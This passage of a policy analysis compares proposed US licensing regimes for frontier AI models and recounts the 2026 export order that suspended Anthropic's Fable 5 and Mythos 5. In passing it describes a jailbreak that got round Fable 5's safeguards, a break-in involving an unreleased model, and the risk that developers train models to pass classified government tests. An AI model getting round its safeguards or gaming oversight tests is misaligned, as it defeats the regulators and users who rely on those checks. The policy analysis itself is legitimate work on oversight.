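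Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican and doctor who chairs the Senate health committee, has drafted the PATIENT AI Act to address the same problems. It would divide AI health products between the FDA and the federal office for health information technology, and let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov. It would also create a way to pay for AI tools. The draft was open for comment until 1 December 2026. The bill covers health products, so it would not settle how the government should review general-purpose models.

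### The arguments over an FDA for general models

The best argument for copying the FDA is that companies produce evidence when they can't sell without it. Meyers West and Kak (2024), in *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, draw on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. They add that rich technology companies can treat fines as a budget item, whereas a company refused approval can't sell its product. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies also have good reason to be honest with the regulator because they depend on it for future approvals. This incentive should be stronger for frontier developers, who release models more often than drug companies release drugs.

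*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) cites drug trials as an example of the independent verification that AI lacks. But drug companies pay for and usually run their own trials, so the independence comes mainly from FDA staff, who can inspect the detailed data and reject the company's conclusions.

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objects that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too broad for one licensing body and that it would have too much power. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball also worries about pressure from both the industry and its opponents. The worry about scope is convincing against a body that judges whether models are useful, but much less so against one that checks for a few catastrophic risks. The worry about power applies to both, but a body that treated truthfulness or political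 balance as part of effectiveness would have far more power, because it would judge the content of a model's answers.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* warns that delaying one frontier model could slow progress across the whole economy. How much it would slow progress depends on what the developer has to prove. MeriTalk reported that the American AI Security Act would give the government 30 days to review a model, with the option of 30 more. Proving effectiveness could take years. Carpenter and Ezell note that the main cost of drug regulation comes from the experiments before the decision rather than the decision itself. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 effectiveness rule had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, though other researchers dispute how much of the fall it caused.

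The Cato Institute argues, more basically, that nobody knows what would make a frontier model safe enough to release. Carpenter and Ezell partly agree. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage, can measure it, and can count how often it happens among thousands of patients taking the same drug. AI regulators have no comparable record for catastrophes, and anyone who fine-tunes a model may change its risks. A model can also do harm before its release if a thief copies and uses it, whereas an unapproved drug on a shelf is fairly harmless.

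Carpenter and Ezell still think regulators could learn to do the job, as drug regulators did over most of a century. But drug regulators learned partly from disasters, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI risks may leave no good way to recover. This is a good reason to start with safeguards against catastrophe, even while the tests are rough, and to leave effectiveness to agencies such as the FDA that review products with a definite use.

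## From application to decision, appeal and revocation

Besides deciding what reviewers should test for, a legislature has to set the procedure for licensing. In a full licensing system, the developer files an application, the licensing body checks that it is complete, and a time limit starts to run. The body then approves the model, approves it with conditions or refuses it, and the developer can appeal. After release, the developer reports incidents and asks for clearance of major changes, and the body can suspend or revoke its approval.

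The American proposals differ most on what happens if officials do nothing and on who can stop a model. The entry for the FRONTIER Act is based on its July text.

| Proposal | What must happen before release | If officials do nothing | Who can stop a model, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A new Commerce Department regulator approves the model | The model stays off the market | The regulator, by withholding approval |
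| American AI Security Act | The NSA reviews the model for 30 days, with the option of 30 more | The developer may release it | The NSA, by recommending changes that the developer must generally make first |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test the model against official safety standards | The standards still apply, but the developer needs no formal approval | The Commerce Secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
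| FRONTIER Act | The developer publishes its own report on the model | The developer may release it | The Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | The developer takes part in Energy Department testing | A developer that has complied may release it | Nobody, on the test results alone |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators assess the developer | The developer may release the model | A federal judge, for an imminent catastrophic threat |

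Hashim and colleagues specified no review deadline or appeal route for the MONITOR Act. If the final law had neither, the general rules for federal agencies would apply. A developer could sue over a refusal or an unreasonable delay, and the court would mainly ask whether the agency had acted reasonably.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would combine a power to block models with a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws.

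### Filing and the review clock

The developer knows far more about its model than the reviewers do, so the review depends heavily on what the developer has to file. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers to hand over code, training data, weights and details of the model's design on request, according to Biometric Update. Officials could ask for whatever they needed, but neither side would know in advance when the file was complete. That uncertainty is tolerable in a testing program without a veto. In a review with a deadline, a developer could use up the reviewers' time with a thin application, and reviewers could delay a decision indefinitely by asking more questions.

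The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether a new drug application is complete enough to review, and for many medical devices it pauses the review deadline while the company answers questions. An AI licensing body could copy both rules on a shorter timescale, perhaps with five working days to reject an incomplete application and permission to pause the deadline once.

The time allowed for a review has to match the work involved. In the earlier staffing example, ten people spent six weeks on each model. Those 42 days exceed the NSA's initial 30, so the agency would use its extension almost every time unless it started reviewing before the developer finished the model. Early access would also help the developer, who can fix a problem more cheaply while the model is still training.

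Common Dreams reported that Amodei's November outline also includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. The wait would give evaluators time even if no official had to approve anything. Meanwhile, the company could sell the model to customers for ordinary work.

### When the reviewers run late

Under American merger law, as under the American AI Security Act, a deadline can favour the companies. Before a large merger, the companies notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by demanding more documents, but if they let the time run out, the companies may merge. Under current drug law, by contrast, a company can't sell a new drug just because the FDA missed its target date for a decision.

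The default matters most when the body is short of staff. With 20 evaluators, the body in the earlier example could properly review only 15 of the 30 frontier models that developers release each year. If silence means approval, the other 15 go on sale without a proper review. If silence means refusal, they join a queue that grows by 15 models a year, and the companies at the back in effect get a refusal without reasons. Both outcomes are bad, but Congress would probably fix the queue sooner, because companies would complain loudly about it, while hardly anyone would notice the missing reviews until something went wrong.

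Senator Sanders's bill would extend the blocking default much further. Companies working on advanced AI would have to suspend that work until regulators had set safety requirements, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. A slow regulator would then delay the whole industry instead of one model.

A sensible default for missed review deadlines would depend on whether the developer can withdraw the model after release. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, officials can still finish a late review and suspend the model, so letting the release go ahead is a fair way to press them to decide on time. If the developer plans to publish the weights, which cannot be recalled, a missed deadline should not count as approval.

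### Who has to prove what

Tests often leave real doubt about a model, and the decision then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose reviewers estimate a 20 percent chance that a model would give serious help with a biological weapon. If the developer must show with 95 percent confidence that the model would not, the body refuses it. If the government must show that the model more likely than not would, it goes on sale. The two rules give opposite results for every model with an estimated chance between 5 and 50 percent, which could be a lot of models with the tests available in late 2026.

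Under an approval requirement, the developer normally has to persuade the body, but the FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the government. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires the Commerce Secretary to show, in a hearing on an emergency order, that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but it does not define the phrase. Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for suspending a contractor, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts borrowed that meaning, the Secretary could act on a 20 percent chance in some cases, so the burden may be lighter than it looks.

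The duty to produce evidence is different from the duty to persuade. The developer should produce the evidence in any system, since it owns the model and can run tests that nobody else can. It is harder to decide who should lose if the evidence is unclear. If a harm could kill thousands of people, the oversight body would be reckless to wait until it is more likely than not. For lesser harms, a developer that had to prove safety to a high standard might never release anything. The developer should therefore bear the burden of persuasion only for catastrophic risks, and the law should state how much doubt is acceptable in those cases.

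The standard for refusal can matter as much as the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is worded broadly, because the bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this requires the risk to be imminent, but not the disaster. A model that could help someone make a weapon in two years carries that risk today, so the Secretary could arguably suspend it now. A developer would reply that "imminent" must narrow which risks count, and a court might agree. Congress should settle this in the text, because the literal reading would turn a power for rare emergencies into something close to a general veto.

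Under the SAFE AI Act, models would ordinarily have to meet official safety standards. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs also describes a separate emergency authority for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues note that the emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. If that happened on 1 March 2027, the standards would begin to apply around 1 September 2028. A company that releases a model every three months would release about six before then.

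### Conditions and legal protection

It is useful for an oversight body to have options between approval and refusal, because without them it will sometimes approve too much for fear of being too strict. FRONTIER's emergency orders can apply to particular customers, purposes or ways of accessing the model, and can depend on whether certain safeguards are in place. For example, the Secretary could let vetted security firms keep using a model that is good at hacking while blocking everyone else. The SAFE AI Act would also allow conditions on development. According to Hashim and colleagues, officials could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight, which could amount to banning fully automated AI research.

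A legislature must also decide whether approval protects the developer from lawsuits. The US Supreme Court has ruled both ways on medical products. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that the FDA's full approval of a medical device barred most state-law claims that the device was unsafe. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it held that approval of a drug's label did not prevent a patient from suing over inadequate warnings.

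For AI models, it is much safer to keep developers liable after approval. Reviewers will miss things, and a developer that is immune after approval has little reason to look for what they missed. Commenting on OpenAI's policy blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology argued that liability for severe harms, without a blanket exemption, would attach consequences to the developer's other duties. It also pointed out that the blueprint stated this only as a principle and left others to develop a workable standard.

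### An official or a judge

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary can stop a model with a provisional order and explain the decision later. The order needs only a preliminary determination and takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The Secretary must normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but can skip this if there is no time.

The company then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The appeal goes to the same department, since the Secretary may choose the hearing officer. The company gets to see all the information behind the order. The bill makes no exception here for classified material, so the Secretary might have to share intelligence with the company's lawyers or not use it.

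No court can ordinarily review a provisional order before the Secretary issues a final one, which can take 45 days. The bill leaves room for claims that the law itself or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional, but it is less clear that a company could argue during those weeks that a particular order violates its rights. After a final order, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn it only if it is unlawful, "arbitrary" or "capricious", and so would have to uphold a reasonable decision even if he or she thought the Secretary was probably wrong.

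Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would have to agree first. This could be quick, since federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within a day. The judge, not the president, would make the decision, but would have no technical staff and might have to decide overnight between the government's experts and the company's.

A compromise would let the Secretary stop a model for a week and require a judge's approval for anything longer. A week is enough time to assemble the evidence, and a mistaken order that short would not usually ruin a company. Forty-five days without ordinary review is hard to justify when competitors may overtake the model in three months.

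The FRONTIER Act does protect developers from another kind of official pressure. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company could sue over any informal attempt to do so. This clause would conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act if Congress passed both. Other laws could authorize such restrictions only if they expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's procedure, so a company could challenge a Homeland Security shutdown order unless Congress added that reference to the AI Kill Switch Act.

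### One model under three of the bills

Suppose a very large developer finishes a model on 1 March, when all the rules are in force, and plans to sell access from its own servers. On 25 March, outside or government testers discover that a persistent user can get the model to give dangerous help with a pathogen. The developer needs until 20 April to fix this.

Under the MONITOR Act, the model can be on sale on 25 March only if the regulator has already approved it. If the regulator has not, it can withhold approval because of the flaw. If testing the repair takes 10 days, the earliest release date is 30 April. If the testers are busy with another company's model until June, the developer has to wait, even though it has done everything right.

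Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA's initial 30-day review ends on 31 March. If the agency finds the flaw on 25 March and recommends a repair, the developer can release the model on 20 April, once it has made the repair. If the agency finds nothing and does not extend the review, the developer can release the model on 1 April with the flaw still in it. An extension would move that date to 1 May.

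Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer can publish its report and start selling the model on 1 March. If the IVO it has hired concludes on 25 March that the flaw creates an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO has 72 hours to tell the Secretary. If the Secretary then serves a provisional order on 28 March, customers will have had the flawed model for 27 days. When the developer has finished the repair, it applies on 20 April to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days, by 4 May.

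If the developer disputes the order instead of fixing the model, it must ask for a hearing by 7 April. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 7 May to decide. The provisional order expires on 12 May, so the Secretary would have five days to replace it with a final one. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the model goes back on sale, and a second provisional order must be based on materially different facts. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times with a new finding.

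The model returns at roughly the same time in all three cases. But in the weeks before that, the FRONTIER Act would let people use a dangerous model, while the MONITOR Act would keep them from using any model, dangerous or not. If the testers had found nothing wrong, the FRONTIER Act would not have delayed the developer, and the MONITOR Act might have delayed it by a month or more.

The FRONTIER Act has a gap in how it handles less severe flaws. If the IVO finds the company's safeguards inadequate but sees no imminent catastrophe, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO has seven more to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The company must also publish a summary and a redacted report. But the July text does not plainly require the company to make the recommended repair, though the Under Secretary's later rules could require corrective action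 in some circumstances. A company that declined could keep selling the model, at the risk of losing customers and getting bad press.

### Incident reports

After a model is released, the licensing body depends on reports of what has gone wrong. Besides the reports due within 72 hours, the FRONTIER Act gives developers 24 hours to tell law enforcement about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report problems, which would help if a company's employees or customers noticed one that managers were delaying reporting. The AI Kill Switch Act allows 15 days for reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. That is a long time if the report is meant to help decide whether to shut down a system.

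The definition of an incident can matter more than the reporting deadline. The Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during structured testing, as well as systems that a company has not offered to others. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began during an evaluation and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover it, even though the break-in helped inspire the bill. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control over a frontier model, including during internal use, and would probably have required a report.

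IVOs would add a second source of warnings. If an IVO decides that its earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this to the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days. The developer has 21 days from receiving the report to send the Under Secretary its response and the IVO's opinion of that response.

### Models that change every few weeks

A drug stays the same after approval, but a developer may retrain its model several times a season. If the developer releases an update every three weeks and each review takes 30 days, it will make 17 updates a year while the reviewers finish 12. Requiring approval for every version would either freeze the model or turn the review into a formality.

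The FRONTIER Act requires a new public report, but not approval, for a "substantial modification". The definition covers significant changes in how a developer deploys a model, such as new features, new fine-tuning options or the release of weights. It sensibly includes giving a model access to a bank account without changing its weights. It is less clear whether it includes retraining that makes a model much better at hacking but leaves it looking the same to customers. The Under Secretary's rules on substantial changes would have to settle this.

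A licensing body could approve a range of future changes along with the model, much as the FDA does for some medical software. One workable set of rules would be:

| Change | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| A repair that only strengthens safeguards | Release it at once and tell the body afterwards |
| Retraining within agreed limits on compute and test scores | Run the agreed tests, file the results and release |
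| New tools or more autonomy, or a score outside the limits | Wait for a short review of what has changed |
| A new base model, or publication of the weights | Wait for a full review |

The limits have to be measured from the last version that officials fully reviewed. Suppose a rise of five points on a cyberattack test triggers a review, and each update adds two. If the developer compares each version only with the one before, no update triggers a review, even though the model has gained 20 points after ten updates. Comparing with the reviewed version triggers a review at the third update, when the total gain reaches six points.

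These rules depend on the developer running many of its own tests honestly. The body could repeat a few tests chosen at random, and an approval could expire after, say, a year, so that even a model with only small changes is reviewed again.

### Penalties

The FRONTIER Act caps fines at $1 million a day for most reporting and assessment violations and $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. The Kill Switch Act caps them at $2 million and $20 million. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets $1 million a day as a minimum, which leaves a sympathetic official or judge less room to impose a light penalty.

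The largest developers could afford some of these fines. A company with revenue of $36.5 billion a year takes in $100 million a day, so a $10 million fine would equal a tenth of one day's revenue. If the model earned more than the fine, the company might simply pay.

Personal and court-ordered penalties are harder to treat as a cost of business. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who willfully violates an emergency order could go to prison for up to 10 years. If the Attorney General shows that a company has broken an order or is about to, the court must order it to comply, without the usual proof that money could not repair the harm. The company can't argue at that point that a final order was invalid. It has to challenge the order before then and obey it in the meantime. Sanders's bill is harsher, with penalties that include the breakup of companies and decades in prison for executives, TechRadar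 reported.

Officials hesitate to use very severe penalties, such as revoking a whole company's license. Revocation would cut off every customer, including hospitals and government offices, over what might be a fault in one model. Companies know that a regulator will more readily suspend a single model.

### Revocation before and after the weights are public

If a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can carry out a revocation within minutes by turning off access or sending customers back to the last approved version. The Kill Switch Act's duty to stay able to shut down a system also covers throttling and suspending it (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). Regular drills would be a cheap and useful addition, because a company that has never tried to shut down a model may not know that many of its other products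 depend on it.

Once anyone can download the weights, revocation achieves much less. The developer can take down the official copy and stop improving the model, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. An order served 27 days after publication, as in the example above, would come long after the first downloads.

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act also applies to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs, unless the Secretary decides otherwise. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who know of the order and act in concert with them. That last group would probably include a cloud company that hosts the model for the developer, but not a stranger who downloaded the weights in the first week and fine-tunes them. A stranger abroad could ignore the order in any case.

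Revocation could still slow the model's spread. Large hosting sites would probably remove it, businesses would avoid it for legal reasons, and most casual users would switch to something easier to find. This would help against careless misuse but do little against determined attackers, who need only one copy and have every reason to keep it. The oversight body would have revoked the approval mainly because such attackers exist.

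The licensing body would have more control if it approved hosted access first and decided separately whether the developer could publish the weights. It could require, for example, 90 days of monitored use before publication. In the invented case, the testers would have found the flaw on day 25, while the developer could still repair every copy.

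## How the US government controlled releases in 2026 without a licensing law

Congress has not passed any of these bills' procedures, but during 2026 the executive branch got Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models from every customer and OpenAI to delay a public launch. Officials used an export rule, private letters and an informal request.

### From Mythos to the June executive order

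In April Anthropic gave a limited group of companies and institutions access to a new model, Mythos. It warned that Mythos was so good at finding security flaws in software that a wider release would be too risky, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. In February and March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

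On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government would choose together. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a major developer could decline to take part.

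Section 3(c) of the order disclaims mandatory licensing, but it only bars officials from reading the section on model review as authority for a "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It does not limit their other powers, and a later clause preserves the authority agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department used its existing authority over exports ten days later.

### The export order of 12 June

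In early June Anthropic released Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public, with safeguards that blocked some questions about cybersecurity and biology. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped attack those safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) recounts that an Amazon researcher then reported a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive passed the report to officials.

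The administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, an official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). In a letter that Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a license to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or its more capable relative, Mythos 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Within hours, Anthropic had turned off both models for everyone, including Americans.

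### How an export rule can stop domestic use

Export controls usually stop companies from sending sensitive goods or technical information abroad, but two features of the American rules also let the government use them against a product inside the United States.

Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule exempts permanent residents but covers people on student and work visas. Officials can also impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. Commerce had, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but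 the breadth of the Anthropic order was unprecedented.

Lutnick's export order did not forbid Americans to use Fable, but Anthropic had no reliable way to tell American customers from foreign ones, so it could comply only by cutting off both. If AI companies start checking passports, a similar order will let most Americans keep their access.

The law probably did not reach this far. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and a person who types a question into Fable never sees its weights, design or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which Commerce explained that potential access to a technology alone is not a release. Commerce also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

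The government could answer that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The essay compares this to ordinary software. With enough work, a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule still excludes that version. It is therefore hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make customer access to a model a controlled release.

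A second theory focuses on the model's answers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that an answer could itself be "technology" if it contains information necessary to build or use a controlled hacking tool. That would support a control on dangerous answers. To justify cutting off every foreign user, including those with harmless requests, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which suggests that many members doubted whether existing law covered it.

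The legal provisions Lutnick cited also fit the order poorly. One concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order applied equally to people outside that scope, such as a Canadian nurse. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It fits better, but it doesn't settle whether using a model counts as exporting it.

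Export law fits model weights much better, since anyone who has the weights has the technology. But a control on weights alone would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and hardly any customers. The rules also exempt published software, so a developer of an open-weight model may be able to avoid them by publishing it. Export controls would then work better on hosted models, which developers can withdraw anyway, than on open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

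### Whether the intervention was justified

Officials publicly gave reasons that Lutnick had left out of his letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Rozenshtein. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own national security systems.

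Anthropic could end the suspension by repairing its safeguards if the jailbreak was the danger, but if the danger was the government's weak defences, it could only wait for the government to strengthen them.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the jailbreak had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without one. It added that nobody can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard would halt nearly all new frontier releases.

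Anthropic's reply is convincing about the demonstration but less convincing about the model. A tester who finds minor flaws has shown that a safeguard failed, but this does not show how much a skilled attacker could do with the same trick. That depends largely on whether the trick also worked on more dangerous tasks, and the government published no evidence that it did.

Officials can reasonably restrict a model before they know whether the alarm about it is justified. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the case for stopping the export first and judging the technical merits later. That approach suits a model on its developer's own servers, because the developer can restore access if the alarm proves false. Even the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes in its severe critique, *The Trump Administration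 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

A suspension of a few days to test the jailbreak would be fairly easy to defend on these grounds. But the controls lasted 18 days, and according to Anthropic, the government had offered only verbal evidence of the jailbreak when it imposed them. The government should give written reasons for an order that cuts off hundreds of millions of people.

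### How the models came back

Anthropic and the government negotiated daily. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that he did not elaborate. The commitment on "releases" could mean anything from giving advance notice of a launch to waiting for approval.

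Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and address them. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests. That phrase is loose enough to cover almost anything an administration wants from a model, not just protection from hackers.

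OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced the change with the words "Bad news". Semafor described the partners as government-approved, whereas OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

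The request to OpenAI makes it less likely that the administration was only trying to punish Anthropic, though it doesn't rule that out for the June order. It also shows how informal pressure works. Nobody ordered OpenAI to wait, and it may have agreed with the security concerns. But Anthropic had turned down a similar request two weeks earlier and lost both models, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would have serious consequences.

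### The unpublished framework and the September accord

On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to go over the review framework that Trump had ordered in June. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. Startups that cannot read the rules cannot plan for them, which puts them at a disadvantage to larger competitors that can ask the officials who wrote them.

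On 9 September a coalition asked Trump to release the framework, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). There are decent reasons to classify the tests, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn which abilities the government fears. Those reasons don't apply to procedural details such as who decides, how long a decision takes and what a company can do if it disagrees.

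The administration's next step was public but much weaker. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a commitment. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor to test them, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

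The accord has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that the signatories did not define who counts as an independent auditor or agree to publish the audits.

The companies agreed to deadlines on 3 December, after meeting the White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, in the wording quoted by CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

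Companies do not need anyone's consent to release a model under the accord, so it is not licensing, even informally. A company could receive an alarming audit and still launch the model a month later without breaking any law.

### Criticism from several sides

The Center for American Progress worries mainly about favouritism. If the rules are secret, it argues, the administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's because the president's family has invested in that competitor. The administration could also demand changes to what a model will say as a condition of release. These abuses are hypothetical, and the think tank does not show that any has happened, though the public would have little chance of finding out if one had.

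Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI policy, worries about the power of a formal licensing body, and that worry applies even more strongly to officials working without a statute. The Free Press reports that Ball has since announced he is joining OpenAI, a move that gives him a stake in how the government treats frontier developers. Londono (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk.

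Members of Congress from both parties complained about the process. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, including Jay Obernolte, asked Commerce which standards and how much evidence it had used (Representative Liccardo's office, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*). On 3 August five Democratic senators sent the administration a letter with nine questions (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). They asked who makes the decisions, how a company can rebut the evidence or appeal, how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and what the legal basis is for changes that officials request informally under the implied threat of an export control.

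The senators accepted that the government needs to act on dangerous models, and cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example. They feared that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June order. This is weak evidence, because share prices rise for many reasons. The worry itself is more persuasive, since a foreign hospital that lost Fable overnight would sensibly want a backup that the US government cannot switch off.

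### How the practice compares with a statutory license

"De facto licensing" means developers need official consent to release a model even though no statute requires it. A statutory license would normally come with a published standard, a named decision-maker, a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal.

| Feature | Export order on Anthropic | Request to OpenAI | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
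| Published standard | None for when a model is too dangerous | None | None; the tests are classified |
| Named decision-maker | The Commerce Secretary | OpenAI named only "the U.S. government" | The NSA director decides which models are covered |
| Deadline | None; the order applied "until further notice" | None announced; clearance took 12 days | Up to 30 days of early access, but no public deadline for a decision |
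| Reasons | None in the letter | None published | No public duty to give them |
| Appeal | Limited | No formal order to appeal | The executive order creates no enforceable rights |

The export order came closest to a real license. Commerce's general rules require officials to decide an export license application or refer it to the president within 90 days, and to explain their reasons if they intend to refuse it. The applicant can usually appeal within the department. The rules cover how officials handle an application, but not how dangerous a model must be before it needs a license. In any case, Anthropic and the government settled the matter through private talks.

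The label fits what happened in June and July 2026, when Anthropic needed official consent to bring back its models and OpenAI waited for consent to launch one broadly. It is less clear whether every frontier developer still needs consent, because the best public evidence covers only two companies over 26 days and the framework that might settle the question is secret. No one outside the government can confirm that the process is regular enough to be called a licensing "system", the term the Center for American Progress uses. An irregular process may be worse for developers than a system, which they could at least prepare for.

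The bills in Congress would replace these practices with written procedures, though of very different strength.

Courts have clarified little so far. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, as Fortune (2026) reported, and the government was expected to fight the ruling. The ruling concerned the supply-chain designation, which is separate from the export order. It gives more reason to suspect retaliation in June but doesn't prove it.

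On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable, asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the export order, according to The Next Web (2026). No ruling had been reported by early December. Congress has exempted export decisions from the review that courts normally give to agency action, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Judges often reject that argument when officials could do the same thing again, as Commerce could.

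## Whether AI models and their outputs are protected speech

The First Amendment bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech", so a developer who calls a license requirement censorship has to show that it restricts some kind of speech. That speech could be the source code people write for a model, the papers they publish about how it works, the weights that training produces, the developer's decisions about how the model should behave, or the output that users read. Each of these has a different claim to protection, and courts have ruled on few of them.

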